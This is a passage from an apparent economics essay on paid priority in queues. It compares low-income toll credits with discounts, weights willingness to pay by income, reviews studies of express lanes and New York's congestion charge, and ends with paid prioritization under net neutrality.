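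where the agency chooses a, b and c. They proved that if c is at least as large as a, the best discount policy is at least as good as the best credit policy. The proof applies to a series of highway stretches in a row, and assumes that no low-income driver would use the express lane without help. If a is larger than c, credits can be better, for example when all low-income drivers value time equally and discounts have nothing to sort.

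The researchers then simulated five weekdays on northbound US-101 from Palo Alto to Millbrae, with tolls of up to $5 on each of seven stretches. They estimated traffic and the value of drivers' time from state road sensors and census data. Their software searched for good tolls, credits and discounts but may not have found the best ones.

When a and c were both 5 and b was 1, 52% of low-income drivers used the express lane with credits and 39% did with discounts. Among other drivers, 10.7% used it with credits and 15.8% with discounts. The lane saved 3.7 minutes with credits but 2.9 with discounts, because more cars used it with discounts. When a and c were both 10, discounts raised 21.1% more revenue than credits and reduced the total cost to society by 6.5%.

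Discounts sometimes did better than credits even when low-income drivers' costs counted five times as much as revenue. Credits did better when those costs counted 20 times as much and other drivers' costs did not count at all. In that case, discounts put more low-income drivers in the express lane (49% versus 40%) but raised their total costs by 2.7%. The number of low-income drivers in an express lane is therefore a poor measure of how much a policy helps them, since they may be paying to use it.

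The choice between credits and discounts depends partly on how the agency spends the toll money. If it can pay the money to low-income drivers in cash, a dollar of revenue is worth at least as much as a dollar off their costs, which favors discounts. If the money goes into a general highway budget, the case for credits is stronger.

Neither credits nor discounts help drivers who earn slightly too much to qualify but not enough to pay the full toll. Discounts also do little for eligible drivers who would pay the least to save time. Chiu and colleagues suggest combining the two and basing the amount of help on income instead of cutting it off at a single limit.

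## Whether willingness to pay shows need or wealth

Supporters of paid priority take a high bid as a sign that delay would hurt the bidder. Opponents take it as a sign of money. A bid depends on both:

bid = need ÷ value of a dollar

Need here means the harm that one more minute of waiting does to a person. A person's welfare weight is the good that a dollar does them, measured in units of the good it does the average person. If a minute's delay does a driver 6 units of harm and a dollar does her 2 units of good, she will pay up to $3 to avoid the delay. A richer driver who would suffer the same harm, but gets only half a unit of good from a dollar, will pay up to $12.

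### The four cars in units of welfare

The four drivers at the junction lost $10 worth of time when served in order of their bids, compared with $24 under a lottery. Suppose a dollar is worth 0.5, 1, 2 and 6 units to them, respectively. Each driver's need is then their bid multiplied by the value of a dollar to them.

| Bid per minute | Value of $1 | Need per minute | Loss, highest bid first | Average loss, lottery | Loss, greatest need first |
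|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 5 |
| $3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| $2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| $1 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| All four | | 18 | 29 | 27 | 22 |

Going by bids is now worse than going by chance, because the driver who bids least has the greatest need and waits longest.

The total loss of 29 units leaves out the payments and the rebate. The drivers pay $6, $3, $1 and nothing, and each gets an equal rebate of $2.50. The first driver ends up $3.50 poorer, a loss of 1.75 units, and the second loses half a unit. The third gains 3 units and the fourth gains 15. The net gain is 15.75 units, which reduces the total loss to 13.25, less than half the loss under the lottery.

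Nearly all of that improvement comes from giving $2.50 to the poorest driver. If the drivers paid and received the same sums but a lottery set the order, the loss would be only 11.25 units. In this example, selling places puts the cars in a worse order than chance would, but the rebate more than makes up for it. Supporters can fairly answer that the richer drivers would not pay unless they got something in return. But if the operator keeps the $10, the drivers lose 37 units, 10 more than under the lottery. The sale then matches the lottery only if each dollar does as much good in the operator's hands as it would do the average person.

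The example proves that payment can do worse than chance, but not that it usually does. As in Condorelli's model, the result depends on whether people who bid more tend to have greater needs. If a dollar were worth 4 units to the last driver instead of 6, serving by bid would cause a loss of 23 units, compared with 24 for the lottery. The two methods do equally well when a dollar is worth about 4.7 units to that driver.

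The arithmetic also depends on the assumptions that one person's welfare can be added to another's and that drivers bid with their own money. For example, a plumber whose firm pays for priority may bid high without being rich or in urgent need.

### What drivers on a toll road pay for

Drivers on Interstate 10 in Los Angeles do not seem to share a further assumption, that each minute of waiting does as much harm as the one before. Bento, Roth and Waxman (2020), in *The Value of Urgency*, studied a 10.5-mile stretch where solo drivers can pay to leave the ordinary lanes. The toll changes every five minutes, and each driver pays the rates in force on entry.

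The researchers had records of 433,623 weekday morning trips on private accounts between February and December 2013. Road sensors told them how fast the free lanes were moving at the same moment. They concentrated on the 9,054 accounts that used the lanes at least five times, and for each one estimated

toll = urgency + (value of an hour × hours saved) + (value of reliability × reliability gained)

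Reliability here reflects how much worse a bad day is than a typical one. Urgency is the amount drivers pay regardless of how many minutes they save. The researchers could separate these parts of what drivers paid because they observed the same drivers on many mornings, with different tolls and traffic.

On average, drivers valued urgency at $3.24 a trip, time saved at $8.19 an hour, and reliability at $17.61 an hour. The average trip saved 4.3 minutes for a toll of $3.73, so urgency made up 87% of the toll, though the paper's main results also give shares of 77 to 81%. Leaving reliability aside, these estimates imply a driver would pay about $3.51 to save two minutes and $4.61 to save ten.

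Bento and colleagues interpret the fixed part as what drivers pay to avoid being late. Use of the lanes rose 10 to 15 minutes before 7:00, 8:00 and 8:30 and dropped just after those times. Some drivers paid so much per minute saved that valuing all their time at that rate would imply an income of about $1.3 million a year. Yet those drivers used the lanes only about nine times a month, and the most common cars in the lanes were Honda Civics, Toyota Corollas and Toyota Camrys.

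Drivers might instead be paying for a smoother or safer lane. To test this, the researchers compared weekday mornings with weekends, when the lane is just as smooth but fewer people have to be somewhere by eight. The weekday premium was still at least $2.41. Drivers also didn't seem to be overestimating the time they would save. When the operator posted signs showing the actual time saved, the estimate for urgency rose to $3.62.

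This evidence supports the view that people pay more when more is at stake for them. It is less informative about whether the people who paid needed the lane more than those who did not, because the researchers observed only drivers who used the lanes and had no data on individual incomes. They also found that the fixed part varied much more between accounts than by hour and day of the week. An account that always pays a lot may belong to someone with a strict employer or to someone with plenty of money.

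Drivers elsewhere may have more flexible schedules. In *Peak-Hour Road Congestion Pricing*, Kreindler (2024) ran an experiment with road charges in Bangalore and found that commuters valued their time highly but were only moderately inflexible about when they traveled.

If urgency is mostly about deadlines, a bid per minute is the wrong thing to ask drivers for at a junction. If being on time for a nine o'clock start is worth $3.24 to a driver, she gains almost nothing from an early green light when she will be late anyway or has ten minutes to spare.

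### How widely the value of time varies

In *The Distribution of Value of Time*, Mattia used the way tolls are rounded on three express lanes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Software recalculates the toll every three minutes from traffic density and rounds it to the nearest 25 cents, up to $8, which means that at 32 points a tiny change in traffic raises the toll by 25 cents. The higher toll deters some drivers, so those who still enter save more time. Dividing the 25 cents by the extra time saved gives the value lane users put on an hour.

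The average was $66.56 an hour, about two and a half times the average wage in Minnesota. Dividing the Los Angeles toll by the time saved gives a similar rate, about $52 an hour. Mattia treats such figures as the value of each minute, while Bento and colleagues treat most of the payment as a fixed amount for arriving on time.

Mattia also warns that simply comparing tolls with minutes saved understates what drivers will pay for a minute, because people in a great hurry accept a smaller saving for the same toll. That would inflate the fixed part in a study like the Los Angeles one. Bento and colleagues partly address this. They reran their analysis using time savings on later days to correct for errors in measuring the time drivers expected to save, and the results barely changed.

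Lane users don't represent all drivers, so Mattia also estimated values for all drivers by finding the spread of values that best explained how many chose the lane at each combination of toll and time saved.

| | Value of an hour | Value of a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Middle driver | $17.42 | $0.29 |
| Higher than three-quarters of drivers | $34.97 | $0.58 |
| Higher than 95% of drivers | $166.05 | $2.77 |

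The gap between the middle and the top is large enough that the order of service matters a good deal. Wealth probably explains some of the gap. Mattia did not know the drivers' incomes, but a rough match with census data for the areas where they joined the lanes suggested that people in places with higher wages and more extreme wealth valued time more. But fewer than 1% of drivers used the lanes every day, which suggests that many people place a very high value on time only occasionally.

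### How governments count a rich person's minute

Officials who decide which roads to build face the same problem. If they value time by what travelers would pay to save it, a bypass for a wealthy suburb will look more valuable than an equally busy one for a poor suburb.

The usual remedy is a single standard value. The UK's transport department long ago decided that an hour of private travel should not count for more when the traveler is better off, according to *Distribution Incidence Research* (Batley, 2026), a report for the department. The values for business travel instead came from a survey of employees and ranged from £5.39 an hour for trips of under five miles to £28.62 for trips of 100 miles or more, in 2014 prices.

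The US transport department has also used standard values for travel time. Bento and colleagues report that its 2015 guidance recommended using half the hourly wage to judge road projects, and Mattia cites a single figure of $13.60 an hour for all local personal travel.

Standard values of time remove the influence of wealth, but also that of urgency. Bento and colleagues calculate that the benefit of the Los Angeles lanes over the period they studied was $1.31 million with urgency included, but $241,399 if only the minutes saved are counted. A standard value also doesn't help decide who goes first at the junction, because the total wait there is the same in any order.

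The alternative is to keep people's own values and weight them by income. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to judging spending proposals, gives a formula for a group's welfare weight:

weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

The weights are based on income adjusted for household size. A group on half the median income gets a weight of about 2.5, and a group on twice the median gets about 0.4. Officials who use the weights must show the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones.

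Batley points out that a standard value and income weights can give the same result. Suppose a person on twice the median income values an hour at £16 and a person on half the median values it at £4. If the exponent in the weighting formula were 1 instead of the current 1.3, their weights would be 0.5 and 2, and both hours would count as £8. With 1.3, the richer person's hour counts as about £6.50 and the poorer person's as £9.85. So if the value of time rises in proportion to income, a standard value slightly overvalues rich people's time compared with the current formula.

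Under the same formula, how much a high bid counts depends heavily on the reason for it, which toll records alone don't show. Mattia's driver at $166.05 an hour values time 9.5 times as much as the middle driver, at $17.42. If the whole difference comes from having 9.5 times the income, the weight is about 1/19, and the hour counts as about $8.90, half as much as the middle driver's. If the two have the same income and the first driver is in more of a hurry, the hour counts 9.5 times as much.

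By the same formula, the four drivers at the junction, for whom a dollar is worth 0.5, 1, 2 and 6, have incomes of about 1.7, 1, 0.6 and 0.25 times the median. Differences of that size are ordinary on a city street. But whether selling places at this junction beats a lottery depends on the exponent, which economists have not settled. HM Treasury's guidance on discounting future benefits lists estimates of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and uses 1.0 for that purpose. With the same bids and incomes but an exponent of 1.0, the total loss is about 22 units when drivers are served by bid and 24 under a lottery, so serving by bid does better. With an exponent of 1.5, the losses are about 36 and 30, so the lottery does better.

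Batley found that no country uses income weights in official transport appraisal, and that only a handful of British traffic models separate travelers by income. The available income data are also less detailed than the models need. The department has considered basing weights instead on the form of transport, trip purpose and distance, which its models already record. Batley prefers weights based directly on income, because people making the same kind of trip can have very different incomes.

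Weighting benefits by income also requires knowing who ends up with them. If a faster commute pushes up rents, the value of a poor tenant's saved time goes to the landlord, so it is wrong to weight it by the tenant's income. This matters less for a single green light than for a new road, but rents would presumably also rise in a neighborhood whose residents always got priority.

### Looking up need, or asking about it

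An allocator that knew each driver's income could apply such weights to the bids. The four bids would become 5, 3, 4 and 6, and the cars would cross in order of need. To encourage truthful bids, the allocator would still charge drivers for the delay they cause, but it would measure that delay in units of welfare and convert it to dollars by dividing by the welfare value of a dollar to the payer.

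The $1 driver would then go first and pay $2. The $10 driver would go second and pay $14, the $2 driver would pay $1.50, and the $3 driver would go last and pay nothing. Nobody could gain by misstating a bid, provided the weights did not depend on it.

This gets the order right but loses the plain auction's most attractive feature, that a rebate can leave everyone better off. The $10 driver loses $24 in money and time, compared with $15 under a lottery. Even an equal share of the $17.50 collected would still leave her worse off than the lottery. She would also have good reason to use a poorer relative's account.

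Income is also only a rough guide to how much a dollar is worth to someone, since a retired person may have a low income and a large fortune. An allocator without income records has even less information and must use the average welfare weight of people who make a given bid, as the ferry operator did.

Data can sometimes show need without a bid. An ambulance's siren and a confirmed hospital appointment are both fairly good evidence. But most urgent needs do not show up in such data. Phone data can show that a driver is heading for a hospital, but not whether she is a surgeon, a visitor or someone delivering flowers. To find out, an allocator would need access to calendars, messages and medical records, and the people with the most complete records would not always be those in the greatest need.

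An allocator could ask people how much they value a resource. But answers about willingness to pay are often biased or inconsistent even in surveys, where respondents do not directly get what they describe. The UK government tells its officials to rely on such answers only when they lack good evidence of what people do. An allocator that acts on the answers also gives people a motive to distort them, as Lin and Jabari's simulations without payments showed.

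Suppose the four drivers can rate their need from 1 to 10 for free, and the driver with the highest number goes first. If everyone is honest, the driver whose need is 3 goes last. If she says 10 instead, she goes first and saves three minutes. The others can reason the same way, and once they all say 10, the allocator has to draw lots, at an average cost of 27 units.

The outcome is worse if only some of the drivers exaggerate. If the driver whose need is 6 tells the truth while the other three say 10, she goes last and loses 18 units. The other three together lose 12 on average, for a total of 30, which is more than under either the lottery or the auction.

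## Whether those who do not pay end up worse off

At the four-car junction, people in the ordinary tier lose unless somebody compensates them. Elsewhere the effect of a paid tier is harder to predict. It can attract people who would not otherwise have queued, which makes the free line even longer. But a toll on a crowded highway sometimes lets more cars through, and then even drivers who never pay may gain.

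### A fast line beside a free one

*The Distributional Consequences of Paid-Priority Queues* (Corvalan, 2025) considers a free service, such as an appointment at a public hospital, with fewer places than people who want one. People get a place by waiting, and the wait grows until enough of them decide the service isn't worth the wait. The provider then adds a fast line for a fee.

Suppose the single line took 60 minutes. After the change, the free line takes 80 minutes, while the fast line takes 20 minutes and costs $12. The table adds up time and money for three people.

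| Value of a minute | Old single line | Free line now | Fast line now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $6 | $8 | $14 |
| 25 cents | $15 | $20 | $17 |
| 50 cents | $30 | $40 | $22 |

The person who values a minute at 10 cents stays in the free line and loses $2. The person at 50 cents pays and gains $8. The person at 25 cents also pays, because the fast line now leaves her better off than the free one, but she is still $2 worse off than before the provider introduced paid priority. The same is true of anyone who values a minute at between 20 and 30 cents. Strong sales of priority are therefore poor evidence that customers like the system, since some buyers would prefer not to have it.

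The free line gets slower because the fast line attracts people with money who previously didn't think the service was worth an hour's wait. They take some of the places, so the free line's wait grows until enough other people give up. Someone who would have waited 60 minutes but not 80 may now go without the service.

In Corvalan's model, income alone determines who gains and who loses. People who would get the appointment under either system compare only the waits and the fee, so how badly they want it doesn't affect which system they prefer. But the model also assumes that everyone dislikes a minute in line equally, so the rich would pay more to avoid it only because a dollar matters less to them. If some poor patients urgently needed to leave, they could be in the bottom row of the table too. The losses in the middle row arise whenever the fast line slows the free one and the operator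 keeps the fee, even without that assumption.

### How much a seller can take

A seller who maximizes revenue can leave customers worse off as a group, even while serving them in a better order. *Exploitative Priority Service* (Gershkov and Winter, 2020) shows this with two customers. Being served second costs one customer $1 and the other $2. Without priority, a coin toss decides who goes first, so on average they lose 50 cents and $1.

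Now the seller offers priority. If only the impatient customer buys it, she is certain to go first instead of having an even chance, which is worth $1 to her. If the other customer buys it too, she has an even chance of going first instead of being certain to go last, which is also worth $1. She will therefore pay up to $1 whether or not he buys. By the same reasoning, he will pay up to 50 cents.

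| | Coin toss | Priority at $1, impatient customer buys | Priority at 50 cents, both buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient customer's total cost | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Impatient customer's total cost | $1.00 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
| Customers together | $1.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Seller's revenue | $0 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cost of waiting alone | $1.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |

At a price of $1, serving the impatient customer first saves 50 cents' worth of waiting compared with a coin toss, but the seller collects $1, so the two customers together lose 50 cents. The impatient customer breaks even, so the patient one, who pays nothing, bears the whole loss. If the seller split the dollar equally between them as a rebate, the patient customer's net cost would return to the 50 cents he expected under the coin toss, and the impatient customer would be 50 cents better off than before.

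The two customers are worse off in total at the lower price. Both buy priority, so a coin toss again decides who goes first, and they have spent a total of $1 for nothing. Gershkov and Winter extend this to 100 identical customers who each lose $1 for every person ahead of them. All of them pay about $50 and wait the same average time as they would without priority. None would gain by refusing alone, because that customer would be behind 99 people instead of an average of 49.5.

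More tiers improve the order of service. But under a mild condition on how waiting costs vary, customers as a group still lose, even with enough tiers for the seller to serve everyone in the ideal order. If waiting costs are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, customers with that many tiers pay exactly twice what the better order is worth to them.

Competition between sellers of priority helps less than it does for ordinary goods. When a seller cuts its price, the new customers crowd its fast line and make priority there less valuable. This makes it harder to take a rival's customers while keeping its own, as an ordinary shop can. With identical customers, two competing sellers each charge what a monopolist serving half the market would charge.

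These results concern a seller who maximizes revenue, which a city need not do. They also show that reduced waiting alone doesn't justify a paid tier, since the fees can exceed the value of the time saved.

### Real people in two lines

Frazelle and Katok studied customers who arrive in turn, see both lines and choose one. Many buy priority before they have anyone to overtake, to stop later arrivals from overtaking them. In one example, 20 customers each lose $1 for every turn they wait, and priority costs $3. In the model, 17 of them buy it, spending $51 in total. Because every customer loses the same amount per turn, the order of service doesn't change their total loss from waiting.

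When customers have different delay costs, paid priority improves the order in which they are served. Frazelle and Katok computed outcomes for 378 combinations of customer numbers, fees and delay costs, all with fairly low fees. In all 378, the total cost of waiting was lower than under first come, first served, but after paying the fees, customers as a group were better off in only two.

The researchers then added rebates for people in the regular line. If the operator returns everything, each person there receives

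fee × number of people who bought priority ÷ number who did not

| Share of fees returned | Cases in which customers as a group do better than under first come, first served |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| A quarter | 12% |
| Half | 29% |
| Three-quarters | 67% |
| All | 99% |

Even if the group gains, some people in the regular line may not. Still, the table suggests that customers usually end up worse off when the operator keeps half the money or more.

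Compensation also changes who buys priority. When fees are low, it encourages people who don't much mind waiting to stay in the regular line, so those who mind more are served sooner. An operator could get a similar effect by raising the fee. In the model, a well-chosen fee without compensation reduced the burden of waiting more than the best fee with it, though customers then went without the payments.

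Frazelle and Katok ran 15 live sessions with ten people each. Each person started with $20 and lost either 50 cents or $1.50 for every turn up to and including their own. Priority cost $1.50. Participants chose a line on their phones, then stood in it, in full view of the people they were passing. The researchers kept the fees in five sessions and divided them among the people in the regular line in the other ten.

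| Average per person | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (calculated) | $15.11 | |
| Paid priority, operator keeps fees | $14.22 | $14.18 |
| Paid priority, fees go to the regular line | $16.01 | $15.13 |

Without compensation, people took home about 93 cents less than they would have under first come, first served. With compensation, they took home the same amount as under first come, first served, instead of the 90 cents more that the theory predicted. The participants had not sorted themselves as the theory predicted. Only people with a low delay cost should have been in the regular line, but about four in ten there had a high one, and many people with a low delay cost had bought priority ahead of them.

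Because fifteen sessions are not many, the researchers also had individuals play 100 rounds each against nine computerized customers. People again bought priority when they had little reason to. At the fee that should have worked best, paid priority reduced the cost of waiting by barely a third as much as the theory predicted. People also kept buying at fees that were too high for them, so a seller could earn nearly 5% more from them than from perfectly rational customers. People in the ordinary tier therefore lose places to some buyers who gain less from priority than they pay for it.

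### When a toll lets more cars through

In all of these models, the operator serves the same number of people in the same time whether or not it sells priority. On a crowded highway that may not be true. Hall (2013), in *Pareto Improvements from Lexus Lanes*, argues that a toll on some of the lanes can leave every driver better off, even before anyone spends the revenue. ("Lexus lanes" is a hostile nickname for toll lanes, and a Pareto improvement is a change that helps some people and hurts nobody.)

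A highway lane can carry about 40 cars a minute past a bottleneck. Once a queue forms, the flow often falls to 36 or fewer. Drivers who have to merge come to a stop, force their way across and leave a gap in front of them. A long queue can also block exits upstream, trapping drivers who never needed to pass the bottleneck. Near San Francisco, where Interstate 238 splits from Interstate 880, engineers found that blocked exits often cut the flow by a quarter.

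A toll that rises and falls during rush hour can spread out departures so that the queue never gets long enough to reduce the flow of cars. If 3,600 cars have to pass a single-lane bottleneck, they need 100 minutes at 36 cars a minute with a long queue, and 90 minutes at 40 cars a minute without one. Rush hour is then shorter, and people who used to leave home very early to avoid it can leave later.

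Tolling every lane would still hurt some people. A poor driver who has to be at work at the busiest time used to wait in traffic, and would now have to pay a toll with money she may not have. If some lanes remain free, she can still wait instead of paying. Hall proves, for a population with one rich and one poor group, that tolling part of the highway helps everyone as long as some rich drivers travel at the peak. Those drivers move to the toll lanes, which leaves enough room in the free lanes for the poor drivers who travel then.

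Hall estimated drivers' preferences on California's State Route 91 and used them to simulate the best possible tolls. When the whole road was tolled, drivers gained an average of $2,300 a year, but some lost more than $3,000. Tolling a quarter of the lanes produced 43% of the total gain and left nobody worse off. These figures come from a model, and no actual toll authority has set its prices this way.

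Hall's result differs from the others because charging raises the number of cars that get through. Suppose four lanes each carry 36 cars a minute in a queue, for a total of 144. If a toll gets one lane flowing at 40, the highway carries 148, and the free lanes have fewer cars left to handle. If the toll is so high that the lane carries only 30, the highway carries 138, and drivers in the free lanes wait longer. An authority can check which has happened by counting cars. Charging cannot produce this gain at the four-car junction, which handles one car a minute whoever goes first.

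### Who gains on Interstate 405

Toll lanes run beside free ones for 17 miles on Interstate 405, which links the suburbs east of Seattle. In September 2015 the state opened the existing carpool lane to paying drivers, and it soon added another lane along part of the route. In an earlier draft of their study, Cook and Li (2023) report that the number of cars getting through later rose by 5% in the free lanes and by a third in the toll lanes. That fits Hall's theory, but the added lane would also have raised the flow, so the counts don't isolate the effect of the tolls.

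In *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, Cook and Li (2024) used every toll paid in 2019, road sensor readings and the toll-setting formula to model the southbound morning commute. Because they did not know drivers' incomes, they used the median income of each driver's neighborhood and the price of the driver's car instead. To isolate the effect of the tolls, they compared the existing road with the same road with every lane free.

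| Effect of the tolls | Dollars a day |
|---|---|
| Drivers' gains from the road, after paying tolls | −29,100 |
| Toll revenue | +37,600 |
| Total | +8,500 |

The average driver on the road saves 1.4 minutes a day and pays 77 cents. The trip gets quicker mainly because about 3% of drivers stop using the highway in the morning. Drivers as a whole are worse off, and the tolls produce a net benefit only because the revenue is larger than drivers' losses.

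Cook and Li found that people in every quarter of the income distribution gain, and that the poorest quarter gains the most, about $5,000 a day. They counted all the toll revenue as returned, so the conclusion would not hold if the state spent the money on something that drivers don't value.

The poorest drivers do well mostly because of where they live. They tend to travel longer stretches of the highway, and the toll rises more slowly with distance than the time saved does, so they save more minutes per dollar. Richer drivers making short trips do badly. Drivers on one of the shortest routes together lose about $3,200 a day, while those on the longest gain about $8,500. Drivers who traveled the same route at the same hour behaved similarly regardless of income. In a city where poor people live close to the center and rich people live farther out, the same toll formula could have the opposite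 effect.

Drivers on this road also switch between paying and not paying. Of the $8,500 total gain, $6,900 comes from being able to decide on the day whether to pay. Someone who rarely pays can leave home a little later, knowing that she can pay the toll if traffic is worse than usual. The poorer half of drivers gets almost twice as much of this benefit as the richer half, because they are more selective about when they pay.

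Cook and Li estimate that drivers value an hour at $20.40 on average, with nine in ten valuing it between $17.16 and $22.59. Mattia's estimates for Minnesota vary far more. If Cook and Li's narrower range is right, the lanes do little to separate hurried drivers from patient ones, and most of the benefit must come from something other than that separation.

In the model, raising the maximum toll from $10 to $12 would increase the total gain by $1,700 a day and help all four income groups, including the poorest. A half-price toll or a $2 discount for low-income drivers would reduce revenue, slow the toll lanes and lower the total gain, though officials might still accept those losses to help the people who get the discount.

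### New York charges for entry

Since January 2025, New York has charged drivers a $9 congestion fee to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street by car in the daytime. The fee buys access rather than priority, but it is a useful comparison because most of the people whose trips it affects pay nothing.

*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps trip records to measure the effects of the charge. It uses a weighted mix of other large American cities to estimate what traffic would have been like without the charge. Speeds in the zone rose by 11% overall. The gain was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers came back when they learned that the roads were faster. The study found little or no effect on air quality, shopping or the number of pedestrians.

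Roads outside the zone also got faster, especially those that lead to it. Trips from the zone to other places sped up by 6.2%, although drivers do not pay to leave. Trips that never touched the zone sped up by 0.4% to 1.9%. *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, a 2025 draft of the same study, values the time saved at $40 an hour.

| Private car trips | Trips a day | Average time saved | Average charge | Drivers' gain or loss a day |
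|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the zone | 274,000 | 2.8 minutes | $7.90 | −$1.7 million |
| All others | 27.3 million | 12 seconds | None | +$3.6 million |

Here the people who pay are worse off and the people who do not pay are better off, before the city spends any of the revenue. A driver going into the zone would have to value an hour at $169 to break even on the average trip. The larger figure comes from a saving of 12 seconds per trip, worth about 13 cents, which few drivers would notice. The table covers only trips that people still made, so it leaves out the loss to those who gave up driving into the zone, who also do not pay.

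Trips into the zone became 8 to 9% faster in the first two months from all five income groups of neighborhoods, according to the original version of *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025). The $9 toll is still a greater burden for people with low incomes. Low-income residents can get half off, but only after their first ten trips in a month.

That early version also found that traffic in the Bronx had slowed by 2.5%, as critics had feared it would if drivers went around Manhattan. The later draft reports faster traffic there too. A congestion charge can either speed up or slow down traffic outside the zone it covers. Cook and colleagues cite research on Milan's charge that found more traffic on roads drivers could use to avoid the center.

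Drivers outside the zone gain more when their road is close to the point at which traffic breaks down. The Queensboro Bridge and the Holland Tunnel lost similar shares of their traffic, but speeds rose over five miles an hour more on the bridge than in the tunnel, because removing a few cars from the bridge made a large difference. Speeds on an empty road would not have risen. This is close to Hall's condition, except that the gains come from fewer cars instead of smoother departures.

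All these estimates depend on guessing what would have happened without the charge. Vital City's *Congestion Pricing, One Year In* uses roughly 200 million taxi and Uber trips to show that speeds in the zone had been falling by about 5% a year from 2022 to 2024, so a simple comparison with the year before would miss part of the benefit. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) argues that comparisons with other cities are weakened by their differences from Manhattan in density, public transit and, above all, the hours when people travel. There is less doubt about the fall in traffic. In the first year, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, a drop of 11%.

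### Ambulances in the charging zone

Ambulances pay no congestion charge, and they should gain if the charge clears the streets. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026) found in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* that ambulances' total travel time in the zone fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6%. Most of the reduction came after the ambulance had reached the patient, although news reports described it as faster response. Ambulances reached the scene 7 to 9 seconds sooner, and the trip to the hospital was 54 to 59 seconds shorter, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Report Shows Yet Another Benefit to Congestion Pricing* (2026).

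The fire department, which runs the city's ambulance service, disputed the finding. It told Streetsblog that fire engines in the zone had responded one second faster in 2025 than in 2024, which it called basically flat. Ambulances had taken 57 seconds longer to respond to life-threatening emergencies there, an average of 9 minutes and 21 seconds, and had slowed down in every other part of the city too. The department blamed short staffing and a rising number of calls. The president of the ambulance workers' union agreed that crews were not seeing faster responses, as Krauth (2026) reports in *Has congestion pricing reduced 911 response times?*

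Both sets of figures can be right because they come from different comparisons. The department compared one year with the next. Chikish and colleagues compared ambulance runs just south of 60th Street with runs just north of it, and measured how the gap changed when the charge began. Suppose short staffing made ambulances 60 seconds slower to reach patients north of the street, but they became only 52 seconds slower south of it. The department would report a 52-second slowdown in the zone, and the economists would estimate that the charge saved 8 seconds. The economists also measured travel time, while the department's response times may include the wait for an ambulance to become free.

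The economists' method has a weak point in the trip to the hospital, where they found most of the time saving. In March 2025, two months after the charge began, the fire department told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital instead of the one they preferred. Brad Humphreys, one of the economists, told Gioino (2026), in *New York's congestion pricing shaved a minute off ambulance response times*, that they chose the comparison across 60th Street partly to deal with this. The order applied on both sides of the street, so its effect should cancel out fully unless it changed journeys more on one side than on the other, for example because the nearest hospitals were at different distances.

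The results also apply mainly to streets near the zone's boundary. The effect was inconsistent deeper inside, which Streetsblog attributes partly to the location of hospitals and to crowds of pedestrians and cyclists.

Time saved before the ambulance arrives probably matters more to patients than time saved afterward, when paramedics are already treating them. Gioino cites a 2013 study by the economist Elizabeth Wilde, who found that each extra minute of response time raised the risk of dying within 90 days by about one percentage point. If the effect is proportional, arriving 7 to 9 seconds sooner would save roughly one life for every 700 to 900 patients. Wilde's estimate does not cover the minute saved on the way to the hospital.

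## Whether selling fast service gives the operator a reason to neglect the rest

In Corvalan's hospital and at the ski lift, the free line slows down because other people pay to go ahead of it. An operator can also slow the free line on purpose, or leave it slow when a cheap improvement would help. Anyone who accepts a paid tier on the condition that the ordinary one stays good has to explain what will keep it good. The longest-running debate about this is over *net neutrality*, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, whoever sends it.

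### How a router lets one packet pass another

The internet carries data in packets, usually of up to 1,500 bytes. A router sends packets down a link one at a time and stores any that arrive faster than the link can take them. If its memory fills up, it discards packets, and the senders have to slow down and send them again.

A 100-megabit-per-second link takes 0.12 milliseconds to send a full-size packet. If 50 packets are waiting, the next arrival waits 6 milliseconds. To give some packets priority, the provider marks them with a code and sets the router to put them in a separate queue that it always empties first. A marked packet then waits at most 0.12 milliseconds, for the packet already being sent, and each of the 50 waits 0.12 milliseconds longer. A gentler rule gives the priority queue perhaps three turns in every four, so that heavy priority traffic can't block everything else.

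Priority is worth nothing on an empty link and becomes more valuable as the link fills. Suppose packets arrive at random, vary in length and take an average of 0.12 milliseconds each to send, and priority traffic uses a tenth of the link's capacity. By the standard queueing formula, priority saves a packet about 0.07 milliseconds when the link is half full and 2.4 milliseconds, 36 times as much, when it is 95% full. A provider that sells priority therefore has a more valuable product when it lets its links fill up.

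In the net neutrality debate, *paid prioritization* means that a website or app pays an internet provider to speed up its traffic to the provider's customers. The term doesn't cover a household buying a faster connection, which neutrality rules have always allowed.

### The profit in a slow ordinary tier

Suppose a provider has 100 customers. Forty are keen on speed and would pay $10 a month for fast service, $8 for decent ordinary service and $4 for poor ordinary service. The other 60 would pay $3 for either fast or decent service and $2 for poor service. The provider can't tell who is who, so it has to set prices at which the keen customers choose the fast tier. If it sells decent service for $3, a keen customer could gain $5 by buying that ($8 minus $3), so the provider can charge at most $5 for fast service.

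| | Fast and decent tiers | Fast and poor tiers | Fast tier only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of fast service | $5 | $8 | $10 |
| Price of ordinary service | $3 | $2 | |
| Provider's revenue | $380 | $440 | $400 |
| Gain to each keen customer | $5 | $2 | $0 |
| Gain to each other customer | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total value of the service | $580 | $520 | $400 |

Making the ordinary tier poor saves the provider nothing and destroys $60 of value, but it raises revenue by $60. The keen customers bear the loss because they now pay $3 more for the same fast service. The other 60 customers get worse service at a lower price. If the ordinary tier had already been free, its price could not have fallen, and those customers would have lost too.

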